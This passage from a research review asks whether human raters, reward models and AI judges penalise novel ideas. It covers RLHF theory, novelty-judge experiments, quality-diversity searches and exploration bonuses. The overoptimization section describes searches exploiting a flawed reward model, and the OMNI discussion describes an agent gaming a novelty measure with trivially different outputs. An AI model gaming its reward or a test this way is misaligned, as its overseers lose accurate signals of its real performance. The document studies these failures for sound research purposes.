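Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative Highwire*, asked 339 professionals in the circus industry to forecast how well new acts would do with audiences, then checked the forecasts against the responses of 13,248 audience members. Some of the professionals created acts and others were managers who chose among them. Creators forecast the success of other people's novel acts more accurately than managers did, but they had no such advantage when judging their own.

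The audience judged the acts regardless of the managers' opinions, so selection cannot explain the managers' errors. But the finding is about accuracy, and an inaccurate forecast can be too high or too low. By itself, it shows that managers were worse at telling good novel acts from bad ones, not that they marked all novel acts down. A poor judge of novel ideas should shrink their estimates more, so the managers' best response might be to discount novel acts more heavily, or to ask a creator who had no stake in the act.

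Nobody has a comparable set of results for grant proposals, because it may take fifteen years before a grant's worth is clear, while an audience can react to a circus act within minutes. Franzoni and Veugelers believe that funders do disadvantage breakthrough research, but they accept that it is still an empirical question whether a process more open to novel proposals would fund more breakthroughs. They cite some contrary evidence from Foster and colleagues, who studied research into previously unexplored chemical relationships. Such work was more likely to have a high impact, but it failed so often that a scientist could expect more reward from a safer path.

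Some funders are creating better data without intending to. The Swiss National Science Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the British Academy have used partial lotteries, in which a panel draws winners at random from proposals that pass its quality bar or that it cannot separate. Proposals that tie for the last places are the marginal cases an outcome test needs. If the novel winners of these draws did better than the conventional ones, the panel had been undervaluing novel work at the margin. A funder might need decades of draws, or to pool its records with others, to get the 680 winners of each kind needed to detect a moderate difference. It would also learn nothing about the proposals the panel rejected outright, which would include the most novel ones if the penalty were harsh.

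## How preference-trained models and AI judges treat novelty

AI developers also use human judgments in place of outcomes. When a chatbot writes a joke or suggests a business plan, there is no result to wait for, so developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how people would score an output, and then use the reward model to train the chatbot. If the raters marked down novel answers, the reward model will too.

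### From human choices to a reward model

Most developers assume that each answer has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters choose a conventional answer over a novel one 60% of the time, the reward model scores the conventional answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

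The gap is 0.41 whether the raters' discount was calibrated, came from a false belief about novel answers, or came from dislike. The three evaluators in the earlier hiring example, who made identical decisions for different reasons, would have produced identical reward models. More comparisons don't show which reason applies, because they only make the estimate of the discount more exact. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about raters' preference for conventional text.

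Developers next train a language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty that keeps it close to the base model, which has only learned to predict text. In theory, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

base probability × e^(r / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the base model was equally likely to give the conventional answer and the novel one, a reward gap of 0.41 has the following effect.

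| β | Share of conventional answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

A mild preference among raters for familiar answers can therefore remove nearly all the novel ones. Raters would then rarely see novel answers, so the hot stove effect could make the discount persist.

### Typical text in the training comparisons

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed that raters favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias, and looked for this preference in the data that developers train on. They measured how typical an answer is by the probability a base model assigns to its wording. In their model, an answer's reward is its true usefulness plus a weight, α, times the logarithm of that probability.

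They estimated α from HelpSteer, a 2023 dataset in which raters scored answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They paired answers to the same request that had equal correctness scores, which gave 6,874 pairs. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival would get the higher helpfulness score about 59% of the time.

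Equally correct answers can still differ in value, though. A typical answer may be clearer or better organised, and raters who scored it higher for that reason were right. The weight could therefore reflect a real difference in value, distrust of an answer that is hard to check, or a preference for the familiar. Risk aversion is less likely, because the raters were reading finished answers rather than backing a plan that might fail. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the typical answers were more useful to anyone.

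Their measure also captures unusual wording more than unusual ideas, so a new idea in plain prose can score as more typical under a base model than an oddly phrased cliché.

Zhang and colleagues then took 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets, released between 2020 and 2024. The preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These pairs were not matched for correctness, so better answers may have been more probable. GPT-4 chose the winners in one dataset, and both people and models chose them in another, so part of the preference came from models.

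If several answers are equally useful, the theory predicts that training raises each one's base probability to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose a base model gives three equally good jokes in the ratio 50:30:20. An exponent of 2 changes their shares to 66%, 24% and 11%, and an exponent of 4 raises the most common joke's share to 87%. This narrowing towards a few answers is called mode collapse.

It is harder to say how much of it is caused by typicality bias, because 0.57 can't go straight into that formula. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the total. With a β of 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.06, and the three jokes would appear in the ratio 51:30:19. A smaller β or shorter answers would make the effect larger.

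### Why models give similar answers

The case for a strong effect also depends on how alike models' answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two visible groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They also compared each model's answers to the same request, across 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 out of a maximum of 1.

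*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%, along with pickpockets, sculptors, glaciers and many others. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics tested.

Their more important objection is that 0.8 looks extreme because it is compared with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that gave different ideas for the same request, 20% to 32% of the pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither team collected answers from people, who might also write mostly about rivers.

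A model that rarely produces unusual answers can still score them highly when someone else writes them, so even proof that its output lacks variety would not show that it penalizes novelty.

Other causes of the similarity have little to do with raters. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2026 study by Karouzos and colleagues in which some families of models lost most of their variety during preference training, while others lost most of it during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers and nobody compares answers. The paper also found that some models are more varied than the human text they should match.

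*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a model should have chosen evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls gave the same one. A preference for familiar writing seems unlikely to explain this. The paper attributes it to how instruction tuning changes the way models make random choices.

Zhang and colleagues found that models recover much of their variety when asked for five answers and the probability of each. Creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by their measure. Training had evidently not removed the unusual answers, but this fits all of these explanations.

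### Answers that people disagree about

Jiang and colleagues also compared people's ratings with those of machines. They collected 31,250 human judgments, 25 for each item, on answers to 50 open-ended requests. They scored the same answers with six reward models and four language models prompted to act as judges. The machine scores followed the average human rating less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them.

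Novel ideas may attract more disagreement among human raters, as pitches on *Shark Tank* did, so an AI judge's scores could correlate less with human ratings of them. But a correlation usually falls when the items' average human ratings are closer together, even if the judge is no worse. Suppose a model's score equals the average human rating plus an independent error with an SD of 1. If the average ratings also have an SD of 1, the correlation is 0.71. If they have an SD of 0.5, the same model has a correlation of 0.45. Disagreement among raters also tends to lower the correlation, because an average of 25 ratings is less reliable when the ratings are more scattered.

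Jiang and colleagues found that reward models predict opinion less reliably on close calls, which is a form of noise. They didn't measure how novel the answers were or what came of them, and their results don't show whether the models penalize novelty.

### Research ideas and later papers

Research ideas can be compared with what scientists later published, which provides something closer to an outcome. In *HindSight*, Bo Jiang (2026) used Llama 3.3, whose training data runs to December 2023, to generate 200 ideas in ten areas of AI. The model could consult papers from before June 2023 for half of the ideas and received only the topic name for the rest.

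He then searched 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025 for close matches to each idea. Each match scored up to 0.6 for citations, plus 0.4 if it appeared at a leading conference. The idea received the score of its best match, or zero if it had none. Separately, the language model Qwen3-32B rated every idea from 1 to 10.

| | Ideas based on papers | Ideas based on the topic alone |
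|---|---|---|
| Matched a later paper | 81% | 42% |
| Average HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Judge's overall rating | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Judge's novelty rating | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| Judge's feasibility rating | 7.68 | 7.09 |

Among the 100 ideas based on papers, those the judge rated more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (correlation −0.29). This is the figure in the paper's abstract, but it covers only half of the ideas. Among the other 100, the correlation was −0.14, which could easily be due to chance.

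This is not a novelty penalty, and may be the reverse. The judge gave high marks to grand, vague proposals, including an 8 for a game-theoretic framework that matched nothing, and lower marks to specific ideas that seemed incremental. Jiang concludes that such judges reward ideas that sound novel. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intern-Atlas*, cite the same correlation but attribute it to models favouring "safe, highly connected concepts". The two explanations call for opposite corrections, and the examples in *HindSight* support Jiang's.

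The correlation could be negative even if the judge recognised novelty perfectly, because an idea scores well only if it resembles something that other researchers soon published, and a very novel idea resembles little. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity. The 30-month window makes it worse, because highly novel papers are slow to gain citations.

The judge, Qwen3, dates from 2025, so its training data probably also included many of the later papers. It may therefore have rated an idea unoriginal because it resembled a famous later paper, even though the idea would have been new in June 2023. Llama had a similar problem, because its training data ran six months past the date when the ideas were supposedly conceived.

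*HindSight* is the only one of these studies to check ratings against later events. Its clearest result may be that the two sets of ideas received nearly the same overall rating, although one set matched later papers twice as often.

### How the wording of the question changes the verdict

A judge's novelty ratings are also useful only if they are stable. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested this with papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They counted a paper as novel if it was accepted, it ranked in the top tenth of its area, and most of its reviewers praised its originality while none disputed it. They reversed each condition to select the less novel papers, which left 154 pairs for a judge to compare.

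In a second set of 154 pairs, they replaced the less novel papers with ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received only the name of the research area. They assumed these ideas were less novel than the best human ones. As a check, a computer science professor compared 30 of the pairs without knowing the source of either idea, and chose the human idea every time. A strong AI judge had got 25 of those 30 pairs wrong.

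The researchers then gave six AI judges the same pairs with different instructions. The table shows how often three of the judges chose correctly in the second set, counting a tie as half a correct choice.

| Instructions to the judge | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the more novel idea, using a detailed definition | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Reviewers found one idea novel and the other not; pick the novel one | 96% | 100% | 95% |
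| Pick the novel one | 77% | 86% | 46% |
| Pick the one that reviewers judged more novel | 72% | 87% | 63% |

Removing the mention of reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from nearly perfect to slightly below chance and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so GPT-5.4 was wrong at least once on each of those pairs, even if some of the labels are wrong.

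Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judges abstracts of five related papers for each idea, which improved some judges and made no clear difference to others. In ten cases where the abstracts had turned a right answer into a wrong one, they found two opposite problems. One judge had called a combination of two concepts novel, but dismissed it as "a direct combination of existing ingredients" after seeing a paper on each concept. Another judge had correctly called an idea a mixture of known parts, but decided it was novel when the abstracts contained nothing quite like it.

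Although GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, could search the literature without limit, it scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts and cost ten times as much. Rewriting every idea as a short plan made the judges more sensitive to the instructions, and some changes to the instructions' wording then altered more than two thirds of the verdicts.

The judges were asked only which idea was more novel, not which was worth more, so the experiment did not measure a novelty penalty and provides no evidence about any of its four sources. It also measured whether the judges agreed with reviewers, not how the ideas turned out. Because the novel papers were among the highest-rated in their areas and the others among the lowest, a judge that recognised good papers rather than novel ones would have done well on the first set.

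The instability matters most when developers use a judge to decide which of two systems has more novel ideas. When Sternlicht and colleagues did this with pairs of models from the same family, changing only the judge's instructions altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. A reported gain in novelty smaller than that could come from the wording of the instructions.

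### Marking novelty down or failing to recognise it

A judge that can't recognise novelty, like the students who underrated original advertising campaigns, can score novel ideas too low even if it has no aversion to them. Better instructions might help such a judge, but they would not help one that recognises a novel idea and still scores it lower, because its error would be in how much it values novelty.

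Developers can also write a penalty in by hand. Wu and colleagues built an evaluator that scores an idea on five qualities, using a map of how about 8,000 AI methods developed from one another. It adds the scores with fixed weights, then subtracts an extra penalty if the idea is high on novelty and low on feasibility, on the grounds that such proposals are usually flawed. Low feasibility has already reduced the total, so the evaluator may count the same weakness twice. Wu and colleagues tested the scores against human rankings of the ideas, which can't show whether the extra penalty is the right size.

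Testing how a judge or reward model treats novelty would require pairs of ideas that are equally good but differ in how novel they are. Researchers would ask which idea is more novel and, separately, which is better. A judge that correctly identifies the more novel idea but favours the conventional one is penalising novelty. If it picks the wrong idea as more novel, it can't recognise novelty in the first place. Zhang and colleagues had data only on which answer was better, and Sternlicht and colleagues asked only which idea was more novel. Jiang's judge rated both qualities, but the ideas it rated were not matched for merit.

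Checking whether a model's novelty penalty is calibrated would take years. The model's training data may include how older ideas turned out, so a fair test needs ideas whose results came after its training. Highly novel papers took about four years to overtake conventional ones among the most cited, and by then developers would probably have replaced the model.

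## Whether correcting raters would help a search steered by their preferences

A preference-steered search uses human preferences, or a model of them, to decide which ideas to keep and develop. When a rater marks down an unusual idea in a contest, the contest loses that idea. An automated search can also lose whatever it could have developed from the idea, because it builds new candidates from the ones it keeps. If a preference-steered search penalizes novelty, developers could correct the raters or change how the search uses their ratings.

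### How the search works

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built an early example in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*. One version repeats five steps to find varied pictures that fit a caption, such as a bear in a national park.

1. **Generate.** An image generator produces a batch of pictures.
2. **Rate.** A rater looks at three pictures and decides which of two is more like the third.
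3. **Update.** The program fits a small model to these answers, which works like a map that places similar pictures close together.
4. **Select.** The program divides the map into cells and keeps only the best picture in each. Another model judges quality by how well the picture matches the caption.
5. **Vary.** The program alters the numbers from which the generator made the surviving pictures, which gives a new batch.

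Methods of this kind, called quality-diversity algorithms, look for many good and different items instead of a single best one. The raters have to keep answering as the search goes on, because the first random candidates are usually poor and may not show the differences that matter later. Ding and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach as many positions as possible. The search scored 72.5 out of 100 when it kept updating the map, 54.5 when it learned the map once at the start, and 74.8 when it was given the correct map in advance.

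They also showed pictures to 50 people. For simple captions, 58% preferred the search's pictures and 32% preferred the best of an equal number of pictures from the ordinary generator. People rarely did the rating during the search. For the robot arm, the program calculated the answers from the arm's position, and for the pictures, a model trained on human judgments supplied them. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar method that also learns from people's answers how to measure differences between solutions.

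Raters in this design decide only what counts as different, not what counts as good, so they have little opportunity to penalize novelty. Even if they did judge quality, much of a novelty penalty would cancel out when the search compares pictures in the same cell. Suppose two equally novel pictures in one cell deserve 55 and 50, and raters take 10 points off both. The search still keeps the better one, which now scores 45 against 40. The penalty would do harm when the search compares pictures from different cells, for example to decide which ones to vary most or which one to show a customer.

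Other searches use human preferences to decide what is worth trying. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) had a program choose practice tasks for an AI agent in a simplified version of the game Minecraft. The program gave more weight to tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing quickly. It then used a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent could already do, and multiplied the weight of the boring ones by 0.001. The task set mixed 15 worthwhile tasks with 90 dull variations, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that were far too hard. The agent did better with this method than when the program chose tasks at random or only by how quickly the success rate was changing.

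A wrong label in such a system is hard to reverse. If ten tasks with equal weights remain and the language model mistakenly labels an eleventh boring, the agent will practise that task about once in every 10,000 attempts, too rarely to make the visible progress that would lead the program to choose it more often. This is the hot stove effect again, though the language model may change the label as the agent's skills grow.

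In a later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model also writes new tasks. Another model call compares each task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is interestingly new. Because the system rewards novelty, the main danger is that the judge can't recognise it.

Two newer systems keep the same basic loop. *EvoPref* (2026) evolves small sets of added weights that adapt a language model to people's preferences. Removing its archive of varied solutions lowered its coverage, a measure of variety, from 82.5% to 71.2%, and its accuracy on a test of preference judgments from 75.5% to 73.1%. *QD-Rec* (2026) recommends items by searching for pairs of an item and a reason to choose it. Language models do most of the scoring, and people rated the quality of the results as a check. The method scored higher on those human ratings than other ways of making a list of recommendations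 more varied.

In most of these systems a model replaces the raters during the search, so correcting the raters would often mean correcting the model or the human judgments it learned from.

### Coaching the raters

Developers could change how people rate. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, suggest several changes to how companies screen ideas for new products. Companies could rewrite all ideas in a common format before scoring and hide whether a person or an AI wrote them, because raters can mistake polished writing for quality. An AI could write the strongest case for each idea before anyone scores it. A company that screens ideas with a model could train it on how products did after launch instead of on what past panels decided.

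The order in which raters judge novelty and feasibility may also matter. De Freitas and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Grumbach and others in which evaluators who assessed feasibility first chose better ideas on average, while those who assessed novelty first chose more varied ideas. A search that can discard its failures may benefit from the extra variation, so asking about novelty first might suit its early rounds.

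Telling raters how often novel ideas succeed can correct a false belief, as it could for a grant panel. But telling them to be more open to novelty gives them no such information. Raters who already discounted novel ideas by the right amount would start to overrate them, and the others might adjust too much or too little. The strongest-case method has the same problem if developers use it only for novel ideas, because it then raises those ideas' scores by an unknown amount.

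The preference model learns from the coached raters' answers and then applies what it learned to thousands of candidates that no person has seen, so any change in the ratings, including one caused by a mistake in the coaching, would affect those candidates too.

### A fixed addition and an exploration bonus

Instead of correcting the raters, developers could add a fixed number of points to every novel item. Or they could keep the estimates unchanged and add an exploration bonus, which is extra credit that uncertain or little-tried options get only when the search chooses what to try next.

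In the earlier shrinkage example, a conventional item rated 70 had an estimate of 60 (the prior mean was 50, and the prior SD and noise SD were both 10). Suppose a novel item is also rated 70, but novel items have a prior mean of 40 and both SDs are 20. Its estimate is 55. The remaining uncertainty has an SD of 7.1 for the conventional item and 14.1 for the novel one.

A search that ranked items by their estimates alone would always develop the conventional item. If it instead adds to each estimate one of that item's own SDs, the conventional item totals 67.1 and the novel item 69.1, so it tries the novel item first, even though that item's estimate is five points lower. The novel item comes first whenever the search adds more than about 0.7 of an SD.

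The bonus gives an untested novel item a 7-point head start over an untested conventional one. The table compares the bonus with a fixed 7-point addition for novelty. The last row shows another novel item, which 24 independent raters have already scored.

| Item | Estimate | SD | Estimate plus 7 if novel | Estimate plus one SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, one rating of 70 | 60 | 7.1 | 60 | 67.1 |
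| Novel, one rating of 70 | 55 | 14.1 | 62 | 69.1 |
| Novel, 24 ratings averaging 54.6 | 54 | 4 | 61 | 58 |

The fixed addition of 7 points puts both novel items ahead of the conventional one, including the item that 24 raters have shown to be worth about 54. The addition stays the same however much the raters learn. Larger additions promote even worse items, so that with an addition of 15, a novel item reliably worth 46 would rank above the conventional one at 60.

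The bonus also helps poor novel items at first, but it shrinks as ratings accumulate. If the novel item with one rating gets three more and the four average 55, its estimate falls to 52 and its total with the bonus to about 61, so the search moves on. If the four average 75, its estimate rises to 68 and it beats the conventional item without any bonus.

A fixed addition also rewards an item for looking novel. Zhang and colleagues warn in their OMNI paper that an agent can exploit a novelty measure by producing many solutions that differ only superficially. Their example of a pointless task is rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations, which an agent could do forever.

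An exploration bonus can't correct a bias that all raters share. Suppose a novel item is worth 65, more than the conventional one, but every rater takes 10 points off for novelty. More ratings shrink the bonus without removing the bias. After 24 ratings that average 55, the estimate is about 54 and the bonus is only 4, so the search abandons the better item.

If developers knew that the raters shared a bias of 10 points, the right correction would be to add 10 to each rating of a novel item before shrinking it, which would bring the estimate to 64. But to learn the size of the bias, developers need outcomes that don't depend on the raters, and those are usually missing where a search relies on preferences.

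### Exploration bonuses in practice

Developers already use exploration bonuses when they train chatbots on human preferences in several rounds, collecting new comparisons each time. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes recent methods as having in common a bonus added to the training objective. In each round, the algorithm in *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) fits a reward model to all the comparisons so far. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty to form a separate optimistic score, which it uses to decide how the chatbot should answer next.

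A bonus can also fail to reward unfamiliar answers. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, analysed bonuses that encourage the reward model to give high scores wherever the chatbot could gain from them. Training also penalizes the chatbot for straying from the base model, so it gains most easily from answers that the base model already gives often, and the bonus goes mainly to those answers. With the most common form of the penalty, the bonus has no effect on what the chatbot learns. Earlier methods often worked anyway because their approximations departed from the theory.

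Li and colleagues designed a bonus that favours rare answers and compared three versions of it with ordinary training. With the most common penalty, the bonus raised one chatbot's win rate against the base model from 78% to between 80% and 81%, and another's from 73% to between 74% and 75%. A reward model both stood in for the human raters and judged the results, so these small gains show only that the chatbots' answers scored slightly better with that model.

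Their test on mathematics problems is more informative, because a program checked the answers. They trained on about 12,000 problems that a model had failed to solve in two attempts, so it rarely produced the right answers. On three sets of test problems, the average chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 57% to about 62%. This is evidence that an exploration bonus helps when good answers are rare and checkable. It is weaker evidence about jokes or business plans, for which the raters' opinion is often the only check.

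Results were stable when the bonus was at or below about 1% of the main training objective, and got worse when the bonus was too large.

Another method draws a random value for each item from its plausible range and tries the item with the highest draw. In the example above, this would choose the novel item about 38% of the time. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) used a version of this method to choose which pairs of answers to send to raters, and reached high performance with far fewer comparisons than with pairs of the chatbot's ordinary answers.

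But the items the search is most uncertain about can be the hardest for people to judge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that questions chosen only for how informative they should be can be hard to answer, such as a comparison between a very bad item and an irrelevant one. If raters guess, the search gains little information from the trial, so the novel item keeps its wide uncertainty and its bonus.

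### The case for caution

The penalty on unfamiliar outputs may be protecting the search from errors in its reward model. These errors are most likely on outputs unlike any that people have compared, and a search for the highest score will tend to find outputs that the model overrates. If developers remove the penalty, the search can go further into these unfamiliar outputs.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much harm this does. Because human comparisons are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons. A language model then wrote many answers to each request, and they kept the one that a smaller model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the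 true score rose at first and then fell.

They found that the true gain followed the formula

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the chosen answers depart from those the language model would ordinarily give, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, choosing the best of about 1,400 answers would give the largest gain, and choosing the best of 60,000 would lose 7% of it. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Reward models trained on more comparisons did better and went wrong less, while those with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing.

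Normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if a reward model's score is the true score plus such noise, the best estimate of the true score comes from the same shrinkage formula a grant panel would use. This estimate always rises with the model's score, only more slowly. A fall means that the errors are unusually large at the extremes or that the search has found ways to exploit the model. The estimate also fell in the earlier example of scores with hidden differences in reliability, where a score of 90 deserved a lower estimate than a score of 70.

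Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far the number of comparisons limits the gain. In their model the true worth of answers is normally distributed with an SD of σ, and the average gain can be no larger than

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all answers that suit a given request, and K is a limit on how far training may move the chatbot from the base model. The reasoning is simple. An answer that nobody has compared has an expected worth equal to the average, however much the program optimizes. All the gain must come from the answers in the comparisons, of which there are at most 2M, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

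If σ and p are both 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9, and a million allow at most 5.4, which is 38% more. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

A real reward model can generalise from one answer to similar ones, so the idealised model is too pessimistic about items close to those that raters have seen. Its pessimism is reasonable for really unfamiliar items. Adding points to those items' scores doesn't help identify the good ones, but collecting more comparisons of novel items does.

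Spread also matters more when a search covers many candidates. Suppose a search picks the highest-rated of 1,000 candidates, and ratings of novel items have a noise SD of 20. With the figures used above, the highest-rated of 1,000 conventional items would have a rating of about 96 and be worth about 73. If the true worth of novel items has an SD of 20, their highest-rated item would be rated 132 and be worth about 86. If that SD is only 10, the item would still be rated 112 but be worth about 54. A developer who sees only the high ratings can't tell a great discovery from a large error unless several raters have judged the same items independently.

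### New feedback or a fixed record

Whether a search should lean towards uncertain options or away from them depends largely on whether it can gather new feedback. If it can keep collecting ratings, trying uncertain options wastes a few trials but helps correct mistaken estimates. Avoiding those options leaves the mistakes in place, as happened with the harsh panel, which approved too few novel ideas to learn from.

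With a fixed record of past ratings, nobody will discover that a choice was too optimistic until it has had its effects. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, studied programs that must learn what to do from such a record, without any trials of their own. They showed that a program that acts on its estimates without allowing for their uncertainty can choose a poor option that got lucky results in a few trials. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty, which "simply flips the sign" of the exploration bonus. The program's loss then depends only on how well the record covers the best course of action. For one standard class of problems, they proved that no method can do much better in the worst case.

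In the running example, a pessimistic rule that subtracts one SD gives 52.9 for the conventional item and 40.9 for the novel one, which widens the gap from 5 points to 12.

The case for pessimism is not airtight, as Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show for a simpler problem. A program has a fixed set of results for several options, with more results for some than for others, and must choose one option. It scores each option as

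average result + a / √(number of results)

where a positive a makes the rule optimistic, a negative a makes it pessimistic, and zero makes it neutral. Xiao and colleagues proved that all three kinds of rule have nearly the same worst case, and that none of them is best in every situation.

Pessimism does well when the record has many results for at least one good option, while optimism does well when it has many results for all the bad options, since any option that is still uncertain must then be good. The first condition is easier to meet. If a random subset of 100 options has many results and the others have one each, the pessimistic rule has a better performance guarantee than the optimistic rule in at least 99% of cases. With two options, the figure is at least half. Actual performance can differ from these guarantees, but simulations confirmed that each rule does better under the conditions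 that favor it.

The record favours pessimism if raters have seen mostly conventional items and some of those were good. It would favour optimism if raters had rejected many conventional items and hardly seen the novel ones, as could happen late in a search that has exhausted the familiar options.

Xiao and colleagues' rule starts from raw averages, so its penalty partly substitutes for shrinkage. An evaluator who has already shrunk the estimates using the right prior would count the uncertainty twice by also subtracting the SDs. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, if the prior is right and the aim is the best average result, no pessimistic rule can do better than choosing the option with the highest estimate. In the example, that is the conventional item at 60, not the novel one at 55. Some extra pessimism is reasonable if the developer doubts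 the prior, which is likely for a kind of item that few people have rated.

### Trying an item and releasing it

Developers can use both rules in one system, one for choosing what to try and the other for choosing what to release. When the search tries an item, a failure may use up a few ratings and some computing time, and the option value of an uncertain item can outweigh its lower estimate. A released item may reach many people, and a bad one may be hard to recall. In the example, the search should try the novel item next, at 69.1 against 67.1, but developers should release the conventional item if they must decide today.

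Coaching and fixed additions blur this distinction because they change the score used to decide what to release. An item that raters place at 55 could be released as a 62. Li and colleagues' bonus carries a similar risk because it is applied when fitting the reward model, so the resulting scores combine an estimate of worth with encouragement to explore. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the optimistic score separate and discarding it before they decide what to release.

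The reward model or the raters have probably overrated the winner of a long search because of the optimizer's curse, so developers should collect new ratings from people who took no part in the search. They should collect more ratings for a novel winner because the estimate of its quality is less certain.

The two decisions are harder to separate when the raters are also the users. A recommendation service that learns from its customers' reactions has to show them an unusual item to find out whether they like it, so every trial is also a small release. The exploration bonus should then be smaller, and items that could cause serious harm should get none. Developers would have to test those items some other way first.

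### What a direct test would compare

None of these studies compared a preference-steered search using corrected raters with the same search using uncorrected ones. Ding and colleagues changed how the search learns what counts as different. Li and colleagues changed the bonus and used a reward model as the rater, so there was no human penalty to correct. De Freitas and colleagues base their recommended changes on research into how people and companies judge ideas. In the studies they cite, people screened a given set of ideas, and no program generated new ones from the winners.

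One of those studies does correct human ratings after the fact. De Freitas and colleagues describe work by Kireyev and others (2025) on 153 idea contests with more than 74,000 submissions. A statistical model combined expert ratings with a language model's ratings, and a company using its ranking could find every finalist while reviewing 28.4% fewer submissions than if it had sorted them by average expert score. Most of the gain came from giving the experts' ratings different weights, which suggests that a plain average can lose some of the information in ratings. But the target was the sponsors' own choices, so if sponsors penalized novelty, the corrected ratings would include the same penalty.

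In a field experiment by Lane and others (2026), also cited there, evaluators received an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each submission, in some cases with a written explanation. The explanations made them follow the rejections more than the acceptances, without making them better at spotting the AI's errors. An AI used to coach raters to be more open to unusual ideas could therefore make them less open if it also explained its objections.

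A direct test would run the same search with uncorrected raters, coached raters, a fixed addition to novel items' scores, and an exploration bonus, giving each version the same number of ratings. It should measure success by something the raters don't control, such as whether a proof is correct or a product sells. It should also record how many poor novel items each version tried, because a correction may not be worthwhile if it leads to one more good item but uses most of the ratings on bad ones.
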